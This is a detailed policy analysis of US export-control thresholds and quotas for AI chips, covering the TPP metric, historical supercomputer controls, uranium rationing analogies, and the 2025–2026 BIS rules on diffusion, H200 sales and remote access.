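Gupta and colleagues' charge of "futility" is more convincing for the 2022 definition, under which Nvidia could keep all of the H100's 16-bit arithmetic performance. It goes too far for the 2023 version, which forced Nvidia to remove most of that performance. By November 2026, BIS was focusing on other issues. Its new rule covers remote access to advanced chips and the design and fabrication of advanced semiconductors, according to Morrison Foerster, which lists no change to the performance thresholds.

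### Many weaker chips in place of a few strong ones

A threshold for individual chips doesn't limit how many of them someone can connect. Matching the peak arithmetic of 1,000 H200s takes about 6,700 H20s, which work together well because Nvidia left their links at full speed. The H20 system would still be expensive, since it would use 3.8 times as much electricity at the chips' rated power and contain 6.7 times as much advanced silicon.

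BIS added the performance density limit to deter this kind of substitution, and the limit works mainly by raising the cost. A buyer can still build a powerful system from uncontrolled chips, but each chip must either be slow or waste silicon. The added cost discourages a company with a fixed budget more than a government willing to pay several times the normal price.

Huawei, the Chinese technology company, shows how far a determined builder can take the approach. Its CloudMatrix 384 system, which it introduced in 2025, links 384 of its Ascend 910C chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, which links 72 chips:

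| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| 16-bit operations per second, per chip | 780 trillion | 2,500 trillion |
| 16-bit operations per second, whole system | 300,000 trillion | 180,000 trillion |
| Power | about 559 kW | about 145 kW |

Each Huawei chip has less than a third of the arithmetic speed of an Nvidia chip, but Huawei's whole system is about 1.7 times as fast as Nvidia's. It uses 2.3 times as much electricity per operation.

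Huawei has since planned much larger systems. In September 2025 it announced the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, with 8,192 chips and a peak of 8 million trillion 8-bit operations a second, and scheduled it for the fourth quarter of 2026. About 1,800 of Nvidia's B300s would provide the same 8-bit peak, so Huawei needs four or five chips to match each B300. Peak figures overstate the practical performance of any system this size, because chips tend to spend more time waiting for one another as more of them share a task.

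Huawei's 910C would have a TPP of about 12,500, and the chips in its Atlas 950 about 8,000. Both are well above the US threshold of 4,800, so Huawei didn't design them to stay below it. The US thresholds limit what Nvidia can sell in China, while the number of chips Huawei can build depends mostly on its access to manufacturing equipment and high-bandwidth memory, which the United States controls under separate export-control entries.

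BIS also defines whole systems. Under the rules described in its 2023 text, a "supercomputer" can perform at least 100,000 trillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200,000 trillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of a hall 65 feet square and 10 feet high. Exporters need a license to supply covered items for such a machine in China, even if the thresholds for individual chips don't apply.

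The H20 performs 44 trillion 32-bit operations a second, so about 4,550 of them in one such space would qualify. A policy group quoted in Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China* said Tencent had very likely breached this rule by installing H20s in a facility used to train a large model. The estimate of 4,700 H20s for Hunyuan-Large makes this claim plausible, but a longer training run would have needed fewer chips, and Tencent may have spread them over a larger space.

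A system definition is harder for an exporter to apply than a chip definition. One commenter told BIS that a computer could be below the threshold when a supplier shipped parts for it and exceed it after an upgrade, so a customer's one-time statement might become inaccurate. BIS replied that it would keep adding known supercomputer operators to its list of restricted companies. It expected exporters to consider whatever they learned in the normal course of business, but not to get a statement from every computer user in China.

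## Thresholds that age as chips improve

Nvidia had to redesign its chips to get below the US thresholds, but a threshold also becomes outdated without any evasion, because new chips are faster than old ones. If the government doesn't change the threshold, the definition covers more and more ordinary hardware, and the best chip that foreign buyers can get without a license falls further behind the best chip on sale. Uranium enriched to 90% is no more potent today than it was in 1946, so Congress never had to revise its definition of nuclear material for this reason.

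### How fast a fixed line falls behind

Del Sozzo and colleagues collected the specifications of 102 Nvidia data center chips released between 2007 and 2025 and fitted an exponential curve to each measure. Peak speed on dense 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years across all the chips, and every 1.32 years among each year's best chips.

Suppose a government sets a threshold at the speed of the best chip on the market. At one doubling every 1.43 years, the best chip's speed doubles 4 / 1.43 = 2.8 times in four years. Since 2 to the power of 2.8 is about 7, the threshold is then about one seventh of the best chip's speed. A doubling time of 1.32 years gives one eighth, and it may be the better guide because the best chips exceed the threshold by the most.

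How fast a threshold ages depends on which property it uses:

| Property | Doubling time, all 102 chips | Where a line set at the frontier stands after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed | 1.43 years | 14% |
| 32-bit speed | 1.67 years | 19% |
| 64-bit speed | 2.05 to 3.79 years | 26% to 48% |
| Memory size and bandwidth | 3.29 to 3.41 years | 43% to 44% |

A limit on memory bandwidth therefore keeps its meaning more than twice as long as a limit on 16-bit arithmetic.

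The long-run trend may overstate future drift. It includes a roughly tenfold jump that began in 2016, when Nvidia added hardware for 16-bit numbers and then the specialized multiplying units. Nvidia could make those changes only once. From the H100 in 2022 to the B300 in 2025, 16-bit speed rose by a factor of 2.3, compared with the 4.3 predicted by the trend. The legal score, TPP, rose by a factor of 3.5 because it also counts the B300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic.

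The 4,800 threshold was just below the score of the A100, a chip from 2020, when BIS announced it in October 2022. Nvidia had already announced the H100, which scores more than three times as high. The threshold is now about one twelfth of the B300's score, or a little under one seventh excluding 4-bit arithmetic.

### The gap between the best chip and the best exportable chip

Del Sozzo and colleagues also measured the gap in chip performance that the rules create between buyers in the United States and buyers in a restricted country. In 2025 the B300 had the highest TPP of any Nvidia chip in the United States, 23.6 times that of the H20, which had the highest of any that Nvidia could export under the published thresholds. When the US government agreed in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 to approved customers, the ratio fell to 3.54. In 16-bit arithmetic alone, it fell from about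 15 to 2.3.

Per dollar, the B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP as the H20 but only 2.57 times as much as the H200. The change in policy thus doubled the TPP a Chinese company could buy per dollar, assuming it got permission.

The change would be undone in about four years if the H200 remained the best permitted chip and Nvidia kept to the long-run trend, since the ratio needs about 2.7 doublings to rise from 3.54 back to 23.6. The policy would then have tightened by a factor of nearly seven without any action by the government.

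These ratios assume that the controls work and that nobody else sells a comparable chip, and neither assumption is quite true. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the H200 as only marginally more powerful than Huawei's Ascend 910C, though they cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity was 5.3% of Nvidia's in 2025 and would fall to 2.2% in 2027. They doubt that any gap will last, and point to Britain's failure to keep its textile machinery from spreading during the industrial revolution. The comparison shows that rivals eventually learn to build what they can't buy. It is less useful for predicting how long that takes, and the best chips keep improving while rivals learn.

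### The earlier case: computers measured in MTOPS

The United States had already tried to control computers by theoretical performance. For more than a decade, export officials scored whole machines by composite theoretical performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2006) then replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), in weighted teraflops (WT), which are trillions of operations a second multiplied by a weight for the type of processor. *Category 4*, a copy of the computer section of the control list from about 2001, has an intermediate figure. The main threshold for national security controls at four dates was:

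| Date | Measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Until 1998 | CTP | 260 MTOPS |
| From 1998 | CTP | 2,000 MTOPS |
| About 2001 | CTP | 6,500 MTOPS |
| From April 24, 2006 | APP | 0.75 WT |

The threshold rose 25-fold between 1998 and about 2001. Computers didn't improve nearly that fast, so the increases mostly made up for earlier improvements. A threshold raised in such large jumps is far too low just before each one.

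Officials also had to remember every place where a threshold appeared. One provision exempted computers of up to 500 MTOPS from certain procedures for exports to countries that supported terrorism. This exemption made sense while controls began at 260 MTOPS. Once controls began at 2,000, it no longer covered any computer controlled for national security, but officials "repeatedly overlooked" it until the 2006 rule. In the list from about 2001, most entries use 6,500 MTOPS, but one software entry still uses 2,000, which seems to be a similar leftover.

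Other thresholds stayed the same for decades. A separate entry, which mattered mainly for countries under anti-terrorism controls, covered computers from 6 MTOPS up, roughly the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from 1985. In 2006 BIS converted this threshold to 0.00001 WT without raising it. By then the entry covered essentially every computer on sale, which did little harm if the purpose was to keep nearly all computers from a few governments. But a threshold meant to separate dangerous machines from ordinary ones fails once ordinary machines reach it. BIS acknowledged that fast progress had led owners of personal computers to look for information about export controls.

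### Why the formula had to change too

CTP had also become a poor way to rank machines, so raising the threshold would not have been enough. It weighted each operation by one third plus its bit length divided by 96, so a 64-bit operation counted as 1 and a 16-bit operation as one half. By the early 2000s, cheap processors had circuits for sound and video that could do four 16-bit operations in place of one 64-bit operation. Those four operations counted as 2, so the circuits could double a processor's score without making it better at scientific work. BIS likewise put the overstatement at up to a factor of two. TPP largely avoids this problem because its weights are proportional to bit length.

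A bigger problem for officials was that CTP gave similar scores to machines they regarded very differently. They worried most about vector supercomputers, expensive custom machines that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers. Anyone could get a comparable score by networking enough ordinary processors, though such a cluster usually did less useful work for the same theoretical speed. In 2004 the Departments of Defense and Energy tested machines and reviewed the government's own needs. An interagency group concluded that CTP had not kept up with computer design and no longer served national security.

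The new formula counted only 64-bit arithmetic and gave vector machines more weight:

APP = sum over all processors of (weight × peak 64-bit operations per second, in trillions)

The weight was 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others, a rough estimate of the share of peak speed each type achieved in practice. A vector machine reached the 0.75 WT threshold at 0.83 trillion operations a second, and an ordinary cluster at 2.5 trillion.

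Since 1999, people had suggested that BIS count processors instead, or add memory and interconnect bandwidth to the formula. BIS objected that these measures were hard to define or required even more confidential data from manufacturers. It still tried interconnect bandwidth in its first definition of AI chips.

Officials set the level at 0.75 WT after considering both what was dangerous and what they could realistically control. Chinese institutions had already built clusters from ordinary parts that ranked among the world's 500 fastest computers. If the United States had blocked exports of machines that fast, American companies would have lost sales and China would still have had the computing speed. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore aimed its controls at a "controllable class" of custom machines and released the rest.

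APP has also become outdated, this time more because of what it measures than because of where the threshold was set. The B300 does only about 1.25 trillion 64-bit operations a second, because Nvidia gave the space on the chip to AI arithmetic. With a weight of 0.3, it scores about 0.38 WT, half the level that marked a sensitive supercomputer in 2006. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, AMD's best chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 on 64-bit numbers but only 1.12 times as fast on 16-bit ones. APP would therefore rate the two chips as vastly different even though they are close rivals for AI work.

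Officials had good reason to leave short numbers out of the 2006 formula, since simulating a nuclear weapon takes long, precise ones. AI developers later found that short numbers were enough for their work, so it made sense for BIS to count them in TPP in 2022. If developers come to depend on something else, such as memory speed, TPP will become outdated too, and raising the threshold won't fix that.

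### Absolute and relative danger

Whether a threshold should move depends on whether the danger it addresses is absolute or relative. If a certain amount of computing lets a group develop a biological weapon, the danger is absolute, because it doesn't depend on how much computing everyone else has. Nuclear weapons are dangerous in the same way, and the IAEA doesn't raise its 8-kilogram figure for plutonium when governments acquire more plutonium. If the worry is that China's armed forces will have better AI than America's, the danger is relative. It depends on the gap between the two countries' AI capabilities, and a chip that was worrying in 2022 may be harmless in 2030.

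The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has relied on both relative and absolute aims. In January 2026 it wrote that its conditions on H200-class exports were meant to keep the destination's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States, which is a relative aim. The concern in its November rule was computing power sufficient to train or run advanced models that could help with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks. That is closer to an absolute aim, though "advanced" implies some comparison with the frontier.

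More efficient algorithms make the choice matter more. If, for illustration, better methods halved the computing needed for a given result every year, the same result would take one sixteenth as much after four years. If the danger is absolute and 4,800 was the right threshold at the start, the equivalent threshold would then be 300, roughly what the AI circuits in a recent phone would score. Even a fixed threshold would be too lenient, and a rising one would be more so. The government would have to lower the threshold every year, and it would soon cover devices that hundreds of millions of people own.

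If the danger depends on one side's capability relative to the other's, better algorithms needn't change the threshold, provided both sides have them. Published methods spread quickly, but one side may lack methods the other keeps secret. A shortage of chips can also lead the restricted side to find more efficient methods first, as when DeepSeek reduced the traffic between its H800s.

A relative threshold for single chips still misses much of the competition, because a country could match its rivals' chips and still fall far behind in total computing power. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months. At that rate, demand grows by a factor of 28 to 256 over four years. Faster chips supply a factor of about 7 at the long-run trend, so developers have to get the remaining factor of 4 to 37 from more chips or longer runs.

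### Raising the line by decision

The simplest response to drift is for officials to choose a new number when the old one seems wrong. BIS did a version of this in January 2026, when it kept the 4,800 threshold but added a second, higher one, at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes a second, to separate the chips that can get case-by-case review from those that can't.

BIS named two chips as examples, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X is the stronger of the two, with a TPP of about 20,900, calculated from AMD's published 16-bit speed, and memory bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes a second. The TPP limit is less than half a percent above that chip's TPP. BIS seems to have decided which products to allow and then chosen round numbers just above their specifications. It offered no analysis of what a buyer could do with a TPP of 22,000 but not with 20,000.

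The rule has an unusual protection against redesign, because it covers only chips that were commercially available in the United States when BIS published it on January 15. A manufacturer can't design a new chip with a TPP of 20,999 and have it qualify under the rule. But no successor to the H200 can qualify either, so the category will empty as makers retire their older products, unless officials make a new decision.

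Even without that restriction, the two figures would age at different rates. The threshold began at 38% of the B300's TPP and 81% of its memory bandwidth. If both properties followed their long-run trends, after four years the threshold would be at about 5% of the best chip's TPP and 35% of its bandwidth. To preserve the original balance, officials would have to raise the TPP figure about three times as much as the bandwidth figure.

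A decision lets officials weigh absolute danger, relative position, foreign competition and diplomacy together. This helps when nobody is sure which matters most, but it makes the threshold hard to predict and open to lobbying. Deciding can also be slow. The 2006 change began with a study in 2004. In April 2005 the United States proposed 0.75 WT to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinates export controls, and the group agreed in December. The President then had to give Congress 60 days' notice, and the rule took effect in April 2006. At their trend rate, AI chip speeds rise 2.6 times in two years. The January 2026 rule, by contrast, took effect on publication because BIS acted alone and without a public comment period.

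Delay in raising the threshold would do more harm under ownership. If the government owned every chip above a TPP of 4,800, it would own more ordinary chips each year, including the RTX 4090s in people's gaming computers. Raising the threshold would mean giving back the chips that fell below the new one.

### A timetable written into the rule

Officials can instead decide in advance how the line will move. The January 2025 rule on chip factories contains a small timetable of this kind, for the transistor counts that let a factory overcome the presumption that a chip falls under 3A090.a. BIS set these limits:

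| Export completed in | With high-bandwidth memory | Without high-bandwidth memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 and 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2027 | 30 billion | 35 billion |
| 2028 | 30 billion | 30 billion |
| 2029 and later | 30 billion | 40 billion |

The 2028 row is probably a mistake. BIS set one higher limit for exports "completed in 2027" and another for those completed in 2029 or later, but left out 2028. Read literally, the rule means that a factory could clear a chip with 33 billion transistors and no high-bandwidth memory by transistor count in December 2027, but not in 2028, and then could again from January 2029. BIS corrected the same entry in February 2025 but left the gap in place. Under one paragraph of the corrected text, factories must also presume that chips *below* 30 billion transistors are controlled, which is the reverse of the evident intention.

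The transistor threshold is scheduled to rise from 30 billion to 40 billion in four years. At that rate it would take almost ten years to double, whereas the number of transistors on leading chips has historically doubled about every two. The presumption will therefore cover a growing share of ordinary processors for phones, cars and laptops. BIS may intend this, since it also lets well-known designers clear their chips by vouching for the performance themselves.

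BIS had previously used a looser figure only as a warning sign. From October 2023, a factory had to inquire further if a product would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. BIS then found that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance thresholds, and that a customer could order dies just below the figure and have another company package them into a more powerful product. The newer limits therefore apply to all the dies in the finished package combined.

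As designers get more performance from each transistor, the new limits could fail in the same way. The H100 has 80 billion transistors and a TPP of 15,832, or about 198 per billion transistors. An equally efficient chip with 30 billion would have a TPP of about 5,900, above 4,800, and one with 40 billion would have about 7,900. The B300 reaches about 269 per billion, mostly because of its 4-bit arithmetic. BIS has some margin because the simplest way to estimate a chip's transistor count overstates it. But the timetable raises the limit, even though more efficient designs are a reason to lower it.

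A timetable depends on officials being able to forecast what ordinary chips will look like. The Wassenaar members relied on a similar forecast in 2005, when they set a threshold for computer technology and software at 0.04 WT. Manufacturers had projected that a processor scoring 0.0384 WT would be in production by the end of 2007, so the members set the threshold just above that score. That forecast covered two years, while the factory rule's covers four or more. These forecasts concern which chips will be common, not which will be dangerous, so a threshold that rises on a timetable suits a relative danger. For an absolute danger, the threshold would have to stay flat, or fall as algorithms improve.

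Published dates let companies plan ahead, but only if officials keep to them. The factory rule also had a deadline of April 13, 2026, after which most designers outside BIS's approved list would have to apply to join it. Days before that deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed it by at least eight months.

In November 2026 BIS changed its rules to rely more on who designed a chip and less on its transistor count. According to Morrison Foerster, the new restrictions on overcoming the presumption apply to designers that BIS hasn't approved or authorized, and depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent company is based. 이 (2026) reports in the Korean news story *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS sharply narrowed the route through approved packaging companies to stop Chinese firms from obtaining advanced chips through shell companies in third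 countries. Restrictions based on a company's location don't become outdated as chips improve, but they also don't depend on what the chip can do.

### Indexing to the best chip on sale

A government could also tie the threshold to the frontier by formula, as tax authorities raise income brackets with inflation. If the rule set the threshold at 30% of the highest TPP of any chip on sale in the United States, the B300's TPP of 56,000 would put it at 16,800, and the H200 would fall just below it. The threshold would then keep pace with the frontier without any official having to choose a new number.

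But manufacturers can move this index in a way that taxpayers can't move the inflation rate. Before the B300, Nvidia's best chip was the B200, with a TPP of 36,000, which would have put the line at 10,800, well below the H200. The B300 is no faster than the B200 at 16-bit arithmetic, and its higher score comes entirely from faster 4-bit circuits. Yet its launch would have raised the line by 56% and put the H200 below it. Nvidia has over 90% of the market for data center graphics processors, so it would largely determine where the line was, and it also has the most to gain from a higher one.

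The rule would also have to define "on sale". Otherwise, a manufacturer could raise the threshold for everyone by offering a few hundred units of a very powerful chip at a very high price. Cerebras, an American company, already sells a processor that takes up an entire silicon wafer. If it counted as a single chip, it could raise the threshold above most of the products the government wanted to control. Officials could require a minimum number of sales or use an average of the best-selling models, but sales figures are confidential, and an inspector could no longer classify a chip from its datasheet alone.

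Indexing rests on the assumption that danger is entirely relative. If a threshold of 16,800 rose with the long-run trend, it would reach about 117,000 in four years, and buyers abroad could then freely obtain chips twice as powerful as today's best. That is the intended result if the aim is to keep a rival about two years behind. But if some amount of computing is dangerous in anyone's hands, an indexed threshold would pass it on a predictable date, and better algorithms would bring that date forward.

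## Allocating computing power by the total

A threshold such as a TPP of 4,800 determines whether one chip is covered. A state that rations chips also has to know how much computing power each user already has, so it must convert a mixed collection of chips into a single number. The units must be additive, so that two users with 100 units each have 200 between them. A unit must also represent the same amount of computing power in every product, or users will choose whichever product it undercounts, and that amount must stay the same for as long as the quota lasts.

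### Rationing uranium-235 by weight

The US government rationed uranium-235 by weight while it still owned all the enriched uranium in the country. Under section 41b of the 1954 Act, the President decided how much the Atomic Energy Commission could lease or sell for civilian use. By August 1955 the United States had set aside about 200 kilograms (440 pounds) for countries that had signed nuclear agreements with it. President Eisenhower released 40,000 kilograms in February 1956 and another 59,800 in 1957, according to the American Presidency Project's *Statement by the President Announcing Determination Making Additional Uranium 235 Available*. The three allotments total 100,000 kilograms.

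President Kennedy raised the total to 165,000 kilograms in 1961, with 100,000 for American users and 65,000 for other countries. A later determination, also in the American Presidency Project, raised these amounts to 300,000 and 250,000 kilograms. The quota grew because more power reactors were expected, but its unit, a kilogram of uranium-235, stayed the same.

The Commission's prices show that the unit is insufficient on its own, because a gram of uranium-235 cost more in enriched uranium than in natural uranium. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, announced the first price list in Geneva in August 1955, according to a newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past. Uranium enriched to 20% cost $25 for each gram of uranium-235 in it. Natural uranium metal cost $40 a kilogram and contained 7.11 grams of uranium-235 per kilogram, so the isotope cost about $5.60 a gram in that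 form. Buyers of enriched uranium were also paying for the work of removing most of the uranium-238.

The value of a gram of uranium-235 depends on the enrichment of the uranium containing it. A kilogram of the isotope takes about 138 SWU to produce in 4.5% fuel and 214 SWU in 90% material, and only the 90% material can explode. Recording the enrichment along with the weight of uranium-235 is enough to correct for this, because two lots that match on both are close to interchangeable, whichever plant made them.

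A quota set by weight also allowed the same amount of uranium-235 when prices changed. By late 1956 the Commission had cut the price at 20% enrichment from $25 a gram to about $16, so a quota of $1 million would have covered 40 kilograms of uranium-235 before the cut and about 62.5 kilograms after it. Eisenhower gave a dollar value for the 1957 total, about $1.7 billion according to another report in Papers Past, but he set the quota by weight.

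When Congress authorized the Commission to supply the IAEA, it set a separate limit for each material rather than one combined total. The limits were 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, 500 grams of uranium-233 and 3 kilograms of plutonium.

### What a total of TPP measures

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips in a group. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748* tells exporters to calculate it "by adding the TPP for each integrated circuit". A shipment of 100 H200s and 50 B300s has an aggregate TPP of 1,583,200 + 2,800,000, or 4,383,200.

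The TPP of a group of chips can be added up, but the total is a combined peak speed, and whether the chips can get near it depends on how they are connected. Splitting a stock of uranium between two buildings doesn't change how much uranium-235 it contains. Splitting a group of chips between two buildings doesn't change its total TPP either, but it may make the chips much less useful for training a large model.

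The unit does worse at comparing products. In November 2026 BIS set a limit of 12,000,000 aggregate TPP on certain remote access to chips. That is about 758 H200s or about 214 B300s. The table shows the most chips of one model that fit within it, using Nvidia's published peaks:

| | L4 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips within 12,000,000 TPP | 6,185 | 757 | 214 |
| 16-bit operations a second, all chips | 750,000 trillion | 749,000 trillion | 482,000 trillion |
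| Memory bandwidth, all chips (GB a second) | 1.9 million | 3.6 million | 1.7 million |
| Link speed per chip (GB a second) | 64 | 900 | 1,800 |

A user who uses the quota for H200s gets 56% more 16-bit arithmetic than one who uses it for B300s, and more than twice the memory bandwidth. The H200s would therefore usually be better for 16-bit training and for chatbots that serve few users at a time. The B300s would be about twice as fast for work that can use 4-bit numbers and isn't limited by memory bandwidth, because the H200 has no special circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. The L4s match the H200s in total 16-bit speed, but each L4's links are only a fourteenth as fast as an H200's, so they would be poorly suited to training a large model.

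Aggregate TPP also does not reflect the age of the chips. About 2,400 of Nvidia's A100s, from 2020, fit within the same limit and do as much 16-bit arithmetic as the 757 H200s. At rated power, the A100s use about 1.8 times as much electricity, and more of them will be close to failing.

Uranium needs one correction, for enrichment, which is the same for every user. A correction for chips would have to include memory, links and number formats, each weighted according to what the user is doing.

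### The quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The most ambitious attempt to ration computing power by the total was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) required a license to export 3A090.a chips anywhere in the world. It exempted most buyers in 18 allied or partner economies, such as Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and kept the existing strict rules for China and other embargoed countries. Every other country got a quota measured in TPP.

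An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,832, which gives these equivalents:

| Provision | TPP | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly exports to one buyer without a license | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Quota for a country, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 | 49,900 |
| Quota for one approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| The same company quota in 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 319,900 |

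The H100 counts are so close to round numbers that officials probably chose them first and converted them to TPP afterward. A country's quota could rise by up to 100% if its government gave the United States suitable security assurances.

The conversion changed what a country could buy under its quota. With 790,000,000 TPP, it could have bought about 49,900 H100s or about 14,100 B300s, and the B300s would have done 36% less 16-bit arithmetic in total. Buyers of newer chips would have used more of their quota on 4-bit speed that some of them didn't need.

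Every country had the same default quota, so India, with 1.4 billion people, got as much as Luxembourg, with fewer than a million. A better unit would not have fixed this, because a unit is only a way to measure how much each user has, not to decide how much each should get.

The country quota also didn't limit the total computing power in a country, because companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approved as "validated end users" had separate quotas. Three of them operating in the same country could have installed up to 15.2 billion TPP there by 2027, 19 times the country's quota. BIS explained in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) that once a company was validated, its existing chips would stop counting against the country's quota. If a country had used its full 790 million TPP and a company holding 300 million of that was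 validated, the country could import another 300 million without any chips leaving.

Small orders under the yearly license exception also seem not to have counted toward a country's quota, because BIS planned to count only licensed exports. Thirty buyers each using the full exception could have imported 807,000,000 TPP in one year, more than the country's quota for three years.

Officials had also not settled whether the quota limited a stock or a flow. The Bureau of Industry and Security described it as the most that a country could have installed through 2027, and chips that failed or left the country would no longer count. But it said it would track progress by adding up the TPP it had licensed "in a given calendar year". A country that imported 400,000,000 TPP in each of 2025 and 2026 would have exceeded the quota under the first description, but neither year's total would have exceeded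 it.

Large American cloud companies that wanted a single approval to build data centers around the world had to keep at least half of their AI computing power, measured in aggregate TPP, in the United States. They could put no more than 25% outside the United States and the 18 favored economies, and no more than 7% in any one of the remaining countries. Setting limits as shares avoids the need to forecast a number, but the shares still depend on the unit used to measure computing power. A company with 100,000 B300s in the United States, totaling 5.6 billion TPP, could install about 353,700 H200s abroad and meet the 50% rule exactly, yet 61% of its 16-bit computing power would be abroad.

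These quotas never limited anyone, so there is no record of how buyers and chip makers would have responded to a quota in TPP. Companies were to start complying on May 15, 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and US allies, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would not enforce the rule. In November 2026 BIS wrote that the rule "has never been enforced" and formally rescinded it. Some of the text had stayed in the regulations until then, and in August 2026 they still required exporters to calculate the TPP separately for each country with an allocation.

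### A cap based on US sales

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips is simpler. It caps a product's shipments to China and Macau at 50% of its US shipments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's detailed text defines both amounts in aggregate TPP, counted from the product's commercial launch to the date of the license application.

For a single product, the choice of unit doesn't affect the cap. A company that has shipped 400,000 H200s for use in the United States may ship 200,000 to China, whether the cap is measured in TPP, memory or number of chips, and the same would be true in ten years. Such a cap can be set without estimating how much computing power is dangerous.

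The limit also blocks one kind of redesign. A chip made only for China, like the H20, has no US sales, so the policy's export limit of half of US sales would be zero. The policy separately excludes such chips by requiring that eligible chips were already on sale in the United States.

Counting several products together brings back the problems with the unit. The H100 and the H200 have the same TPP, but the H200 has more and faster memory. Suppose a company has shipped 300,000 H100s and 100,000 H200s in the United States. If it could add the two together, it could send 200,000 H200s to China, twice as many as its American customers had received. The rule's summary refers to shipments "of that product", which suggests that BIS wants a separate count for each, although the detailed text is harder to follow.

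BIS added conditions to protect American supply that don't use TPP. The exporter must certify that the sales won't delay any existing or new order from a US customer for its advanced chips, and that it won't divert factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for US users. These conditions address the actual shortage, which is in factory capacity. A B300 gets about 1.8 times as much TPP as an H200 from each square millimeter of logic, so silicon used for China's H200s could have produced considerably more TPP as B300s.

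The capacity condition is hard to check, though, because it depends on what a factory would have made otherwise. When factories are full, almost any wafer used for a Chinese order could have gone to an American one, but when they have spare capacity, the condition does not constrain the exporter.

### The limit on remote access

The November 2026 rule limits total computing power to close a gap in the export rules. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to those rules, and reaffirmed it in 2014. A Chinese company that couldn't import an H200 could therefore rent one in another country. Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026) described the new rule as a move to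 stop such rentals.

The rule still regulates hardware exports. An exporter needs a license to send covered chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the data center will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies based in China or another embargoed country. BIS will review applications case by case.

The requirement can also apply later, without any new shipment. Suppose a data center in Japan owns 2,000 H200s and rents 500 of them, which total 7.9 million TPP, to a Chinese company. If it rents the company another 300, the total rises to 12.7 million and the operator needs a license. Data centers that were already above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

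The total covers a single data center or a group of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as sites that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents out 600 H200s in Tokyo and 600 in Osaka would have two totals of 9.5 million each if the sites were separate, and one of 19 million if they were linked. The firm says companies should consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on how the total is calculated.

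It is unclear whether a data center operator must add its customers' computing power together or count each customer separately. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to computing power for "companies" from the embargoed countries, while Wiley describes it as applying to computing power for "an entity". If three unrelated Chinese customers each rented 300 H200s from one data center, their combined total would be 14.2 million, but each would have only 4.7 million.

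The total also leaves out time. TPP measures speed, so 12,000,000 TPP counts the same whether a customer uses it for an afternoon or a year. At 40% of peak speed, 757 H200s would take about 85 days to do the 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations that training Tencent's Hunyuan-Large probably needed, and about four years to match the training computation of the largest Llama 3.1 model. A customer within the limit could therefore train a respectable model from 2024, and could do more computation by using the chips for longer.

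A customer could also rent 700 H200s from each of five unconnected operators and have access to 55 million TPP while each operator stayed below the limit. Slow connections between the sites would make it hard to train one large model on all of them, but would matter little for running copies of a finished model. The H20 falls outside 3A090, so a data center with only H20s could apparently rent out any number of them without a license under this provision.

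The Bureau of Industry and Security said that the rule was "further aligning" the treatment of remote access with that of physical shipments, but the rules for the two still differ greatly. A company needs a license to ship one H200 to China, while a data center outside China can let a Chinese company use 757 H200s without triggering the new requirement.

Nuclear regulators never had to write a rule like this, because nobody can use uranium remotely. It has to be physically present in the bomb or reactor. The nearest counterpart is toll enrichment, in which a customer sends natural uranium to someone else's plant and pays for the separative work. But the customer still has to bring the enriched uranium home, and it meets the legal definition throughout the journey. A company that rents chips can download the trained model, or just the answers, over the internet. If regulators want to limit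 the use of a chip separately from its location, they have to find out who the data center's customers are, and they can't learn that from the definition of the chip.

### Sixteen H100-equivalents

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would cover much smaller totals. The treaty would ban anyone from holding more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want a coalition led by the United States and China to stop AI from advancing toward superintelligence. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligent AI likely to cause human extinction if developers build it with anything like current methods.

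An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so counting other chips this way requires a conversion rate for each. Sixteen H100s have a total TPP of about 253,000, so a limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows four B300s if chips are converted by TPP. It allows seven if they are converted by 16-bit speed and six if by memory bandwidth. Nvidia commonly sells both chips in servers of eight, so a laboratory could keep two full H100 servers without monitoring, but not one full B300 server under any of the three methods.

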